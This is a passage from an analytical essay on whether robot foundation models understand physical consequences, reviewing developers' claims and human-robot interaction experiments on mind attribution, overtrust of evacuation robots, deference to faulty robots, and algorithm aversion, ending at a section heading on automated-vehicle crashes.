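Chen and colleagues say developers' claims "escalate continuously" while the core of the networks and the method of verification stay the same. Their point about verification is the stronger one, because developers went on relying on the task success rate, which can't distinguish recognising a task from handling its physics.

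Chen and colleagues' case for a continuous escalation is less convincing. Their table lists OpenVLA-OFT before π0, which appeared four months earlier, so in order of publication the claim about inherited reasoning comes before a more modest one. The five claims also concern different things, which makes ranking them by strength partly subjective. Chen and colleagues present them as representative examples and don't claim to have surveyed the field. They concede that developers don't always state the assumption the paper criticises.

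Chen and colleagues observe that π0's developers, like RT-2's, blamed the robot data when their network's results were unreliable. They grant that these explanations are plausible. But if people credit successes to the vision-language model's knowledge and blame failures on the data, no result can count against the claim that such knowledge is enough for physical skill.

### "Understand" and "reason" in announcements

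Robot makers use "understand" in several senses, sometimes on the same page. Physical Intelligence writes that language models can supply a "theoretical" understanding of physical tasks, which is close to what Ryle called "knowing that". It also uses the word for what he called "knowing how" when it writes that a robot without basic skills doesn't "understand how to perform" the parts of making a sandwich. The company hopes that a rich enough range of behaviours will provide "meaningful physical understanding", and that future models might understand the world much as our brains do. Its success and progress figures are evidence of know-how, but they don't measure whether the robot can predict what the butter will do.

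"Reasoning" often refers to one part of a system. The robot company Figure describes its Helix 02 as three layers, in an announcement reproduced in Robots and Startups' *Pi wins humanoid olympics then Figure drops new Helix 02 brain*. The lowest layer controls the whole body, the middle one connects the sensors to the motors, and the top one enables "semantic reasoning over extended tasks". As evidence, Figure offers a four-minute autonomous task with 61 actions. The robot could complete it by working out what remained to be done or by following a learned order. A tester could undo a finished step halfway through and see whether the robot went back to it.

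The "ER" in the name of Google DeepMind's planner, Gemini Robotics ER 2, stands for "embodied reasoning". A customer quoted by Physical Intelligence reports a "significant step up in intelligence, throughput, and reliability" with each new model. Success rates and the number of items packed per hour can support the claims about reliability and throughput, but they can't show whether intelligence rose separately.

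Such words are shorthand among engineers. Even Holson, who is careful in his claims about what robots can do, told Scientific American that a pretrained network "already understands what a teapot is". He meant that the network doesn't have to learn about teapots from scratch, but a buyer could easily take him to mean that the robot knows hot tea scalds.

### The argument from new homes

Developers have a serious reply to the charge of memorisation. Physical Intelligence claims "open-world generalization" for π0.5, which it presented in April 2025 as able to clean up kitchens and bedrooms that were not in its training data. A network that only replayed recordings would fail in these rooms because the cupboards, lighting and dishes are different. The company says it aims to teach a varied enough set of behaviours that new ones take little extra data, much as language models combine what they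 have learned to handle new requests. In a remark quoted by Brooks, Figure's chief executive goes further and envisages one humanoid that serves "millions of tasks".

Robots' performance in new homes is good evidence against literal memorisation, because there are far too many possible kitchens to store, as with the entries in Block's table. It is better evidence than Holson's contest in one respect, because Physical Intelligence knew his tasks in advance and collected demonstrations of them, so the contest mainly measured how quickly a developer can teach a robot something new.

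A third possibility, between memorising rooms and understanding consequences, is that the network recognises plates and cups almost anywhere and handles them in a few ways that nearly always work. New kitchens vary greatly in how objects look and where they are, but much less in how objects behave, since plates weigh about the same from home to home. A robot could therefore tidy a hundred new kitchens without needing to predict that an unusual object would slip or spill. Stronger evidence of understanding would come from new homes where some familiar objects behave unexpectedly, such as a milk carton left open, provided the developers reported every attempt and every time a person took over.

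## Experiments on how people judge what a robot understands

Rodney Brooks said that one good performance "fools us" into seeing general competence. Experimenters can test this claim by showing people a robot, or pictures or a description of one, and asking what it wants, knows or can do. People readily describe even simple moving things in mental terms, but these descriptions are weak evidence of what people expect those things to do. People are more discriminating than Brooks suggests when they judge what a robot will manage next, but they rely on assumptions that work for humans and may fail for robots.

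### Seeing minds in movement

Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel gave the classic demonstration in *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior* (1944). They showed 34 students a short film of two triangles and a disc moving in and around a rectangle with a side that opens like a door, then asked them to write down what happened. Only one student described the film almost entirely in geometrical terms. The others saw living beings, mostly people, and told stories about them.

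The shapes had no sensors or goals, so people evidently need very little to start describing something as if it had a mind. But Heider and Simmel had designed the movements, so a student who wrote that one shape was chasing another was partly recognising what they had put into the film, just as the puns of Block's table machine came from its programmers.

In *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (2007), Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner had about 2,000 people compare 13 characters online, two at a time. The characters included a baby, a frog, God and a sociable robot called Kismet. Participants rated which of the two was more capable of, for example, feeling pain or making plans. Across 18 such capacities, two dimensions accounted for nearly all the differences between the characters. The researchers called one "experience", which includes hunger, fear and pain, and the other "agency",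 which includes self-control, memory, planning and telling right from wrong. People credited the robot with some agency but almost no experience.

Planning involves making predictions and using them in control, so people seem readier to credit a robot with these abilities than with feelings. It is less clear whether grasp of significance belongs with agency or experience. Knowing that a falling glass could hurt a toddler may seem to require only knowing right from wrong (agency), or also some idea of what pain is like (experience). The participants read about Kismet and saw its picture but did not watch it do anything, so their answers show what people think of such a robot in general, not what they infer from its skill.

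### Do people mean what they say?

Marchesi, Ghiglino and colleagues (2019), in *Do We Adopt the Intentional Stance Toward Humanoid Robots?*, based a questionnaire on Dennett's intentional stance. They made 34 picture stories, each with three photographs of the humanoid robot iCub grasping, pointing, looking at something or moving its head. Each story came with two explanations, one referring to a mental state such as curiosity and the other to a mechanical cause such as calibration. The 106 participants, all Italian speakers, moved a slider towards the explanation they found more plausible. Overall they leaned towards the mechanical explanations but chose a substantial number of mental ones.

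The results depend on how the researchers worded each pair. Before the study, 14 philosophy graduates rated the sentences from 0 (totally mechanical) to 10 (totally mental), without knowing that they were about a robot. The sentences meant to be mechanical averaged 4.3, close to the middle of the scale, and Marchesi and colleagues rewrote 15 pairs. Explaining an action without suggesting a mind is apparently hard.

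People may also choose the mental explanation without believing it. Marchesi and colleagues point out that people may only treat robots as if they had mental states. They give the example of a frustrated user asking a phone's voice assistant "why are you so stupid?" Few people who do this have a theory about how intelligent the phone is.

Sam Thellman, Maartje de Graaf and Tom Ziemke reviewed 155 studies in *Mental State Attribution to Robots* (2022). In general, people attributed mental states more readily to robots than to computers, and more readily to humans than to robots. But the findings conflicted, partly because some researchers relied on what people said and others on non-verbal behaviour or brain activity, so the review doesn't clearly show whether people believe the mental descriptions they use. Non-verbal evidence isn't necessarily better, since people flinch at monsters in films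 without believing in them. *I Am Looking for Your Mind* describes an experiment that used pupil dilation to predict how sensitive individuals are to hints of human-likeness in a robot's behaviour. Pupil dilation is a sign of mental effort, but it doesn't show what a person believes.

Another approach is to infer people's expectations from how they move. Connor Brooks and Daniel Szafir (2019), in *Building Second-Order Mental Models for Human-Robot Interaction*, had 102 people steer a character past a virtual robot on a grid. They told participants beforehand whether the robot would stand still, move at random, head for a fixed goal or chase them, and checked that the participants had understood. The participants' moves gave some indication of which behaviour they expected, though the inference was noisy.

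People's expectations of how a robot will behave matter more for safety than whether they mean their mental descriptions of it literally. One person may say that a robot arm "knows" a glass is full, and another that it has registered the weight. If both therefore expect the arm to slow down, both may stand too close to it and risk injury if it doesn't.

### From one task to another

Soh, Xie and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction*, tested how far people generalise from a robot's performance. They recruited 32 people with an average age of 24, and proceeded as follows:

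1. Participants sorted 12 tasks into two categories and two levels of difficulty.
2. They rated from 1 to 7 how much they trusted the robot to succeed at three of the tasks.
3. They watched it succeed twice or fail twice at tasks from one of the groups.
4. They rated the same three tasks again.

In one version, a real Fetch robot picked up household objects or drove around a laboratory that resembled a studio flat. In the other, a simulated car parked or drove through junctions in virtual reality.

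Watching the robot changed people's trust in it mainly for similar tasks. With the household robot, their trust in a new task differed from their trust in the task they had watched by an average of 0.28 points if the two tasks were in the same category, and 1.78 points if they were not. One participant trusted the robot with a can of chips because it was shaped like the soda bottle the robot had already picked up. Ratings in the other category also changed, but by less, so a success at fetching a bottle did raise people's trust that the robot could find the door, as Brooks would expect, but only a little.

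People's scores on a questionnaire about general trust in the robot correlated strongly (0.93 to 0.94) with their trust in it to do tasks like those they had seen, but less strongly (0.5 to 0.6) with their trust in it to do tasks in the other category. Researchers who ask only how much people trust a robot will miss such differences between tasks.

Task difficulty also affected how far trust carried over. After people saw the simulated car succeed at a task, their trust in it for an easier task differed by 1.25 points from their trust in it for the task they had seen, compared with 2.43 points for a harder task. Soh and colleagues report the same pattern for the household robot, though the two averages they print for it show the opposite and appear to be mixed up. After failures, people seemed to carry their distrust over to harder tasks more than to easier ones, but this result was not statistically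 clear.

Both habits are reasonable when the performer is a person, but a robot's abilities may not go together in the same way, as Apollo's results with light bulbs showed. The experiment can't show whether the participants' expectations were accurate, because the experimenters had programmed every success and failure.

Xie, Bodala and colleagues (2019), in *Robot Capability and Intention in Trust-based Decisions across Tasks*, asked whether people also infer what a robot is aiming for. Their 400 online participants played a game with a simulated drone that searched for targets. Each time, they could let the drone choose between two locations or give up some points to steer it themselves. Some drones were capable and succeeded in 66% of searches even in thunderstorms, while others always failed in anything but clear weather. The drones also differed in their attitude to risk. Each chose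 the location with the higher expected utility, where an outcome worth n points had the utility

U(n) = (1 − e^(−αn)) / α

and α was 0.8 for cautious drones and −0.2 for daring ones. For example, if the choice is between four certain points and an even chance of seven or nothing, a cautious drone takes the four. A daring drone gambles, although this brings it only 3.5 points on average.

Half the participants believed that another person was steering. Those who knew they were dealing with a robot rated ability, on a scale from 0 to 1, at 0.52 for the capable drones and 0.29 for the less capable ones. They rated willingness to take risks at 0.66 for the daring drones and 0.42 for the cautious ones. At the end they chose one of four descriptions of their drone. Between 52.5% and 70% chose correctly, depending on the type of drone, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

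People had the most trouble judging the drone that was cautious but not very capable. In the robot group, 22.5% mistook it for a capable drone, compared with 52.5% of those who thought a person was steering. Xie and colleagues suggest that it succeeded more often because it chose safer locations. A developer's choice of which tasks to film could mislead viewers in the same way.

Participants then judged the drone in two new tasks, mapping and fire-fighting, without seeing any results. Mapping required the same ability to take photographs in bad weather, while fire-fighting involved a similar choice between safe and risky locations. Ratings of ability changed by 0.14 from searching to mapping and by 0.17 from searching to fire-fighting. Ratings of risk-taking changed less for fire-fighting (0.16) than for mapping (0.22). Participants thus carried each judgement over more to the task where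 it was more relevant, but the differences are small, particularly for ability.

People decided whether to let the drone choose based on how capable they thought it was and whether its attitude to risk matched their own. Overall trust alone predicted these decisions less well. People reported more trust in a supposed human player than in a robot, but they didn't hand over control to the supposed human significantly more often.

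These inferences about risk come closer than the others to judging whether a robot understands why outcomes matter, because they concern how it weighs success against failure. But a drone with α set to 0.8 avoids risky locations without understanding why a crash would matter.

### Appearance and speech

People often form expectations of a robot before it has done anything. In *Singing the Body Electric*, Dennler, Nikolaidis and Matarić (2024) trained statistical models to predict people's ratings of 165 robots from the robots' appearance. About 30 people rated each robot after seeing only still pictures. The best models reduced the squared error by about 32% for competence and 76% for tactile interaction, compared with predicting the same average rating for every robot. Appearance is therefore a good guide to what people expect, at least for physical contact.

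Some of these expectations are sensible, since a robot without arms cannot carry a glass. But a well-made hand shows only what a robot could do with a good enough controller. People may also find a robot's face human without thinking that the robot plans its movements. *The Intentional Stance Test-2* distinguishes anthropomorphism, which includes seeing faces in clouds, from the intentional stance, which concerns only mental states.

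Dennler and colleagues also cite a 2015 study by Elizabeth Cha, Anca Dragan and Siddhartha Srinivasa, in which people expected robots that spoke to be better at handling objects. The two abilities are technically unrelated, and some robots use separate networks for them.

### What people make of success rates

Developers usually describe a robot's performance by its success rate, which people without technical training might misread. In *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates*, Sheidlower, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested whether they do, using results from real robots. They collected 16 tasks from published evaluations of three control networks, including OpenVLA. The tasks included moving kitchen objects, closing an oven door and wiping a cutting board, and the robots succeeded in about 66% of attempts on average.

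The researchers recruited 112 people online and excluded 11 who did not finish or repeatedly failed checks. Each participant saw all 16 tasks, each with a different combination of four kinds of information, from none to all four. They answered questions on a five-point scale and then watched a video of the robot succeeding or failing. The researchers picked successes and failures at random in proportion to the robot's real success rate.

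The examples in the table are for moving a bottle of tea to the refrigerator door. The percentages show how many participants agreed at the end that the information was useful.

| Information | Example | Found it useful | Made people more comfortable with the robot | Improved predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated success rate for this task | 1 in 5 | 79% | Yes, if high | Yes |
| Likely failure at this task | Picks up something other than the tea | 63% | No | No |
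| Past success rate at a similar task | 4 in 5 | 84% | Yes, if high | No |
| Past failure at a similar task | Grasps a can, then stops | 71% | No | No |

People were more comfortable having the robot do the task at home, and trusted it more to work on its own, when its success rate was higher. The rate accounted for about a quarter of the variation in their answers. Descriptions of failures did not make people more comfortable, nor should we expect them to, since someone who learns that a robot tends to drop vases may be right to become less comfortable. But each kind of information, including descriptions of failures, made participants feel better able to assess the robot.

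This is good evidence against the view that lay people simply misread performance. Success rates shifted their judgements in the direction experts intend, and many asked for more information than developers usually report. Some wanted to know how bad a failure could be or whether the robot could recover from it. One asked about the robot's past experience with similar tasks "in different environments or settings", which is close to asking for the tests that change the scene.

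It is less clear whether people are as confident as they should be. When given the estimated success rate for the task itself, they predicted the outcome correctly 61.9% of the time, while always predicting success would have been right about 66% of the time. But the scoring was harsh, because the researchers never asked for a prediction. They counted people who agreed that they were confident of success as predicting it, and everyone else, including the undecided, as predicting failure. Sheidlower and colleagues also found that when people were most confident, the estimated success rate averaged only about 76%. Those people may have been overconfident, since about one attempt in four would fail at that rate, or they may have meant only that this robot looked better than the rest.

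The "estimates" were also unusually accurate because they were the robots' real success rates. The researchers presented these as the robots' own forecasts because they had no working system that could produce them. A household robot might estimate its chances much less accurately, and some participants trusted the estimates without question.

Nineteen participants said that whether they used results from another task depended on how similar the two tasks were. This is sensible, but similarity is hard to judge. To pair the tasks, the researchers tried using language models and comparing the task descriptions, but found that independent judgements by three people were more consistent. Even these judgements would help little if two tasks that look alike to a person are very different for the robot.

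To see whether people want different information when a robot is in front of them, Sheidlower and colleagues put a robot arm in a university lobby, where it repeatedly tried to place soup cans on a shelf. It usually succeeded but sometimes missed a can, dropped one or pushed one into the shelf. The 14 participants again found all four kinds of information useful. They also worried more concretely about the consequences of failure. One asked whether the robot would "damage anything or anyone", and another thought of a can falling on her ceramic floor. The sample is too small to show whether seeing the robot in person changed people's judgement, but their questions were about which outcomes matter, and people can't learn that from a success rate.

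### Showing and explaining a robot's limits

A robot can reveal some limits through the way it moves. In Kwon, Huang and Dragan's *Expressing Robot Incapability* (2018), a simulated robot tries to lift a cup that is too heavy. If it merely reaches for the cup and stops, onlookers may think that it has crashed. The researchers instead had it keep its gripper on the cup and raise its elbow, as if straining. Their program chooses a smooth movement that makes the sum

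Σ ‖v_b‖ ‖w‖ (cos θ_b)^k

as large as possible without moving the gripper or hitting anything. Here w is the movement the gripper would have made if the robot had succeeded, v_b is the movement of another body part b (the elbow, shoulder or base), and θ_b is the angle between the two. The formula favours large movements in the intended direction, and a higher k gives more weight to direction.

The researchers showed 120 people online one of five such tasks, such as lifting the cup or opening a locked cabinet. Half saw the new movement, and half saw the robot repeatedly approach the point where it got stuck. Of those who saw the new movement, 95% picked the right goal from four options, compared with 60% of the others. Those who saw the new movement also ranked the correct cause of the failure higher among five explanations, with an average rank of 1.98 compared with 3.02.

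When participants compared the two kinds of movement, they found the straining robot more trustworthy and were more willing to work with it. Greater trust isn't necessarily an improvement, because both robots fail to lift the same cup. Kwon and colleagues hoped that people would also become better at judging what else the robot could do, but they did not test this. Straining might even lead people to think that the robot notices its own weakness, when its program has only calculated what the elbow should do. The method also covers only tasks in which the gripper cannot move any farther, and the robot has to detect that it is stuck, so it cannot warn people about a failure it doesn't foresee, such as a spill.

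Explaining how the robot works is another option. *Why robots should be technical* (Hindemith, Vollmer and colleagues, 2020) used a robot that learns the names of objects. The robot recognises an object only by a printed marker, accepts only certain phrases and follows a fixed sequence of steps. The researchers made three videos in which a person unknowingly breaks one of these rules, for example by saying "It is a cup" when the robot accepts only "This is a cup".

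Hindemith and colleagues analysed answers from 122 people in four groups. One group received no extra information, one first watched a video explaining the robot's components, one saw a display of what the robot was detecting and doing during each interaction, and one had both. Over the three videos combined, only the group given both was clearly better at explaining the errors than the group given neither, although the explanation alone did help with the missing marker. They suggest that the display was confusing without an explanation, while the explanation alone left people unable to tell what the robot was doing at a given moment.

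People who explained all three errors also rated the robot as less human-like and easier to use than those who explained none. The researchers did not assign people to understand the errors, so this doesn't show that understanding them changed people's view of the robot. People who already thought of it as a machine may have found the errors easier to explain.

Such an explanation would be harder to write for a VLA, because nobody can list the phrases it accepts or the steps it follows. But developers could tell buyers about known tendencies. For example, the robot may carry out a familiar task in a familiar scene even when asked to do something else. Researchers would still have to check whether these warnings help people predict the robot's mistakes.

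### Asking about consequences directly

Most of these experiments measure what people expect a robot to be able to do or how much they trust it. Few directly test whether people think it understands the consequences of its actions. If someone rates a kitchen robot arm's ability to put a glass on a shelf at six out of seven, we can't tell whether she believes that it foresees spills or only that it does the job well on a level shelf.

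A better experiment could show people the arm's nineteen successes and have them predict what it will do in new situations, such as whether it will slow down for a full glass, choose the level end of a sloping board, or refuse to put a glass above a cot. Half the participants could first see it cope with a changed shelf, to test whether this changes their predictions about the cot as well as those about shelves. The experimenters would then run the arm in each situation and count how often people had expected too much of it. Participants could also say whether the arm "knows" what it is doing, to show whether people who use the word expect anything different from those who avoid it.

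## Experiments on deferring to robots

A parent may let a robot arm carry glasses over a cot because she thinks it foresees spills, because she is busy, or because she assumes the manufacturer has tested it. Experiments show that people often follow robots that have just made mistakes, but they provide much less evidence about why. Some people say the robot knew more than they did, or that nobody would have programmed it to mislead them. A person can believe either without thinking that the robot understands the consequences of its actions.

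### The staged fire

Paul Robinette and four colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology expected people to stop following a robot that had proved a bad guide. They describe how they tested this in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016), and Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) adds details:

1. A robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot", which a hidden researcher was controlling, led each participant to a conference room. It guided half of them badly, for example by entering the wrong room and circling twice.
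2. The participant closed the door, filled in a survey about robots and read a magazine article. Nobody had mentioned an emergency.
3. The researchers filled the hallway outside with artificial smoke, which set off a smoke alarm.
4. When the participant opened the door, the robot was standing there with red lights on. Its arms pointed to an exit at the back of the building, away from the signposted door through which the participant had come in.

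All 26 participants followed the robot, including the 13 whom it had guided badly a few minutes earlier.

Most participants said afterwards that they felt the robot knew more than they did, or that nobody would or could have programmed it to lead people astray. Those who gave the first reason may have meant only that the robot had more information. A robot connected to the building's smoke detectors could have information about which corridor was clear, as an alarm panel does, without foreseeing what smoke does to people. The second reason is trust in the programmers. Wagner reports in *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations* that the participants had focused on the robot and few had noticed the exit sign, so most were not choosing the robot's advice over the sign.

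The team then tried to make the robot less convincing. In some variants, it stopped moving on the way to the conference room and an experimenter announced that it had broken down. In another, it pointed during the emergency to a dark room blocked by furniture. Robinette told R&D World (*Would You Trust a Robot in a Burning Building?*, 2016) that, of the 42 participants across the main experiment and the variants, 37 followed the robot, two waited beside it and three left by the marked exit. All 26 participants in the main experiment had followed it, which means only 11 of the 16 in the variants did.

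Six people saw the robot point to the dark room, and most of them still did not leave the way they had come in. According to a passage quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*, only an error during the emergency itself deterred people from following the robot. Each variant of the experiment had only five or six participants, too few to show how much each kind of error matters.

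The main result, that all 13 participants followed the robot, is also less conclusive than it sounds. If bad guidance had reduced the share of people who follow from 100% to 80%, all 13 would still follow about one time in twenty. The smoke was in the hallway they had arrived through, so going another way was sensible whoever suggested it. The researchers considered that participants might have known they were in no real danger, followed out of politeness, or thought they had to follow to complete the experiment. Participants did give the emergency low scores for realism.

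Later work makes it unlikely that the result was a fluke. In *Characterizing evacuee behavior during a robot guided evacuation* (2023), researchers set off a smoke alarm without warning during an experiment with 112 people, some alone and some in groups. A robot offered to lead them to a distant, less familiar exit, and about 95% followed it. This confirms that people will follow a robot out of a building, but it doesn't show what they think the robot understands.

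### Odd requests from a faulty robot

In *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?*, Salem, Lakatos and colleagues (2015) had people visit a house with a companion robot that either worked properly or moved erratically and got their preferences wrong. The robot then asked them to do some unusual things, such as throw away the owner's unopened letters and pour orange juice on a plant.

The robot's errors made people rate it as less reliable and less trustworthy, but had little effect on whether they did what it asked. The kind of request mattered more, including whether its effects could be undone. People were apparently thinking about the consequences themselves. Anyone who poured the juice on the plant is unlikely to have done so because the robot seemed to understand plants. They may have assumed that the experimenters owned the plant and had approved the request.

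A field experiment by Serena Booth and colleagues (2017) removed that assumption. Their robot waited outside a locked student dormitory and asked people to let it in, and the students did not know they were in an experiment. Wagner reports that 80% opened the door when the robot had the excuse of delivering food. Fifteen people said in interviews that they had considered that the robot might be carrying a bomb, and 13 of them had let it in anyway.

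So people comply with robots even when no experimenter seems to be involved and even when they suspect danger. But holding a door open is a habit, and people can do what a robot asks without deferring to its judgement.

### Reversing a judgement about a target

Colin Holbrook and colleagues tested deference to a robot's judgement more directly in *Overtrust in AI recommendations about whether or not to kill* (2024). Participants in a simulated drone mission briefly saw aerial images and had to decide whether a target was an enemy or a civilian. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random, and participants could change their minds before deciding whether to fire.

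When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their identification in most cases. Their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%, no better than guessing. They had no way to know that the advice was random, and since the task was hard, it was reasonable to take a second opinion seriously. But they gave too much weight to an adviser whose accuracy they had never seen.

This experiment offers some of the best evidence that beliefs about a robot's mind matter, because people who considered the robot more intelligent also trusted it more. However, the researchers did not control how intelligent people thought it was. Someone who has just deferred to a robot may call it intelligent to justify doing so. People can also think that a robot is good at recognising targets without thinking that it understands what killing a civilian means.

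People trusted the robot about equally whether it was physically present or on a screen, and they trusted the most human-like version only modestly more than the least human-like one.

### A friendly robot that searches badly

Attention from a robot might make people defer to it even if it performs poorly. In *Cognitive Trust in HRI*, Manor, Cohen and colleagues (2025) varied a robot dog's attentiveness and search performance separately. Eighty students took turns with the dog to search an outdoor area for cubes that showed how to decipher a code. A hidden researcher controlled the dog. It found useful cubes when performing well, but only one when performing poorly. The attentive dog followed the student around, did a "happy dance" when she found a useful cube and lowered its head when she didn't. The inattentive dog kept its distance. Each student worked with a dog that had one of the four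 combinations of attentiveness and performance.

The students then did nine puzzles. In each, they chose which of four shapes completed a pattern. Before each answer, the dog walked to the shape it recommended. It was right on the first three puzzles but wrong on five of the remaining six. The researchers had told the students that the dog was still learning and might make mistakes. They gave the students no feedback.

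In the questionnaire, students trusted the attentive poor searcher about as much as they trusted the good searchers. They trusted the inattentive poor searcher much less (p < 0.001).

The students' answers to the puzzles followed the same pattern, but less clearly. Students who had met the attentive poor searcher copied more of the dog's wrong answers than those who had met the inattentive one, a difference that would arise by chance about one time in twenty. Averaged over all the groups, neither good searching nor attentiveness clearly increased copying. With only about 20 students per group, the experiment is weak evidence that friendliness makes people defer, but fairly good evidence that it raises the trust they report.

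We also can't tell how much of the copying was deference, because no group solved the puzzles without the dog. Students who found a puzzle hard might have picked the same tempting wrong answer on their own.

The interviews suggest that attentiveness affected trust in more than one way. One student trusted the dog "because it made me feel that I could count on it", which sounds like warmth. Another said, "It sensed me, it shows how sophisticated it is". She inferred one ability from another, much like people who expect a talking robot to be good with its hands. Students did notice bad searching, and rated poor searchers' competence at 5.5 out of 9 on average, compared with 7.0 for good searchers.

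### When a robot contradicts a person's memory

In *Who Should I Believe?*, Wang, Calvo-Barajas and colleagues (2025) showed 176 online participants a video of a care robot in a family home. The robot tells its user that it is 4 pm and time for her medicine, but she remembers that she should take it at 5 pm. Participants said what they would do in her place. Most (113) chose the robot's time, 53 chose the time she remembered, and ten chose neither.

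They then explained the disagreement. The table shows how many followed the robot, according to what they thought was the most likely cause.

| Most likely cause | People | Followed the robot |
|---|---|---|
| The user's own mistake | 63 | 87% |
| A clock change | 16 | 63% |
| A fault or wrong setting in the robot | 35 | 46% |
| Somebody else had altered the information | 35 | 34% |

Of the 70 people who suspected a malfunction or interference, 28 still followed the robot. Wang and colleagues see this as a tendency to overtrust, but most people seem to have deferred when they thought the robot's record was right and stopped when they had a reason to doubt it. The video also doesn't show which time was correct, so it is hard to call this overtrust. Deferring to the robot need not mean thinking it understands medicine, since most of us would trust a calendar over our memory without thinking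 that of the calendar.

Participants gave their explanations after making their choice, so some may have looked for a cause that justified it. The design helps to check this, because in half the videos the robot explained its record when the user questioned it, and mentioned an iPad on a shared family account. The robot's explanation raised the share of participants who suspected that somebody had altered the information from 5% to 35%, and lowered the share who blamed the user from 50% to 22%.

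If these beliefs influenced people's choices as strongly as the table suggests, the explanation should have reduced the share who followed the robot by about 15 percentage points. The share fell by 10 points, from 69% to 59%, which could easily be chance in a sample of this size. The result fits the view that beliefs about the robot's record lead people to defer to it, but it can't rule out that people chose first and explained their choice afterwards.

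Wang and colleagues also varied how sociable the robot was. The sociable version greeted the user, recalled earlier conversations and gestured as it spoke. It persuaded 62 of 88 people, compared with 51 of 88 for the plain version. The difference is in the direction one would expect from Manor's results, but again it could be due to chance.

### Separating the explanations

None of these experiments varied only what people believed about a robot's understanding. A researcher could do this by repeating the staged fire with the same robot, smoke and gestures, but telling one group that the robot predicts how smoke will spread and another that it always points to the same exit. If both groups followed it equally often, belief in its understanding would be unlikely to explain why. A third group could see an ordinary illuminated arrow instead of the robot. If people followed the arrow just as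 readily, they could follow the robot without attributing any more to it than to a sign.

Low effort is another possible cause, since following a robot often saves work. In an experiment by Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery*, 16 people chose 60 times each between sending a simulated hospital robot to deliver medicine and steering it themselves. They had a counting task to do as well. A successful delivery by the robot earned 50 points and a failed one cost 100, while steering by hand always earned 30. The robot succeeded 75% of the time, so sending it was worth on average

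0.75 × 50 − 0.25 × 100 = 12.5 points

This is less than half of what steering by hand earned. Yet participants sent the robot about half the time even when the researchers' statistical model classified their trust as low. They may have found steering tedious, or they may never have worked out the odds. An experimenter could test these explanations by making steering easier for some people and telling others the robot's success rate.

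The table lists ways to isolate the remaining explanations.

| Possible cause | Design that isolates it | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed endorsement by the experimenter | Conceal the experiment, or have the experimenter disown the robot | Students let in a robot that no experimenter had introduced. Some people followed the guide robot even after an experimenter had called it broken |
| Time pressure | Give the same advice with and without a deadline | Wang and colleagues found deference in a questionnaire, so an emergency isn't necessary |
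| Social warmth | Vary friendliness and keep the advice the same | Manor and colleagues found a clear effect on reported trust and a weak one on copying |

The causes may also combine. Georgia Tech Research Institute suggests that the guide robot became an "authority figure" that people were more willing to trust under the time pressure of an emergency. This is plausible, but the experiment did not test the same robot and choice of exits without an emergency. An experimenter who says a robot is broken may not fully remove its authority, because people who later see it lit up and pointing may assume someone has repaired it.

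### Giving up on a robot after an error

People also make the opposite mistake and reject a good system because they have seen it fail. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey found in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015) that people who had watched a statistical model make forecasts were less likely to rely on it than people who had not, even if they had seen it do better than a human forecaster.

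People can lose trust in robots in the same way. In *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2017) had people find their way out of a virtual maze twice, choosing each time whether to use a robot guide. Bad guidance roughly halved the trust they reported, and people who trusted the robot less were less likely to use it again.

In the staged fire, by contrast, everyone followed the faulty robot. A real alarm, a physical robot and the presence of researchers may all have contributed to the difference, but they changed together, so we can't tell which mattered. The difference does make it risky to predict from a simulation whether people will stop following a faulty robot in a real corridor.

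The timing of an error also affects people's trust in a robot. Manor and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment by Jin Xu and Ayanna Howard in which early errors typically led to a lasting loss of trust, while robots that began well tended to keep people's trust. They also cite work by Munjal Desai and colleagues (2012), who found that trust fell more steeply when a reliable robot became unreliable than when a robot had been failing all along.

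In the delivery experiment, the robot justified each failure with one of four kinds of message. Mangalindan and colleagues estimated how each kind affected the chance that a person's trust would be high in the next round.

| What happened | High trust stayed high | Low trust became high |
|---|---|---|
| Successful delivery | 100% | 21% |
| Failure, then denial of a mistake | 88% | 0% |
| Failure, then short explanation | 83% | 0% |
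| Failure, then long explanation | 74% | 10% |
| Failure, then apology and promise | 67% | 4% |

The differences between messages are uncertain because there were only 16 participants. But by these estimates, people who had lost trust seldom regained it after another failure, whatever the robot's message. The robot had a different name in every round, so one robot's failure lowered people's trust in the next. This could make people underrate a more reliable robot, but here all the robots were equally unreliable, and people who stopped sending them scored more points.

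A well-timed message can restore trust in a robot without any improvement in its performance. In simulated evacuations run by Wagner and his colleagues, a robot guided people badly, then apologised or promised to do better. The message worked better just before people had to choose an exit than straight after the mistake. In one comparison, trust was 23% with the early message and 70% with the late one. The promise gave people no evidence that the robot had become a better guide, so trusting it was no more justified than before.

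A robot's performance nevertheless affects trust more than most other things about it. *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Influencing the Development of Human-Robot Trust* (Hancock et al., 2011) pooled the results of earlier studies and found an average correlation of 0.34 between performance and trust, compared with 0.03 for attributes such as a robot's appearance or personality. Performance therefore accounts for about 12% of the variation in trust.

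The estimate comes from a few studies, most of them about robots much less capable than today's. It also concerns trust, which can change without deference changing. People trusted Salem's faulty robot much less, but they were almost as willing to do what it asked.

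## Crash investigations and driver reliance on automated vehicles

Automated cars are the skilled robots with the longest public record. After a serious crash, investigators can often reconstruct second by second what the software detected, predicted and did, which people watching a kitchen robot can rarely do. Some of these cars have an automated driving system that does all the driving, sometimes with an employee on board who can take over. Others have a driver assistance system, such as Tesla's Autopilot, that steers and controls the speed but that the driver has to supervise the whole time. Crashes involving automated driving systems are mostly evidence about what the software failed to predict or act on, while those involving driver assistance are also evidence about what drivers assumed.

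### A woman pushing a bicycle

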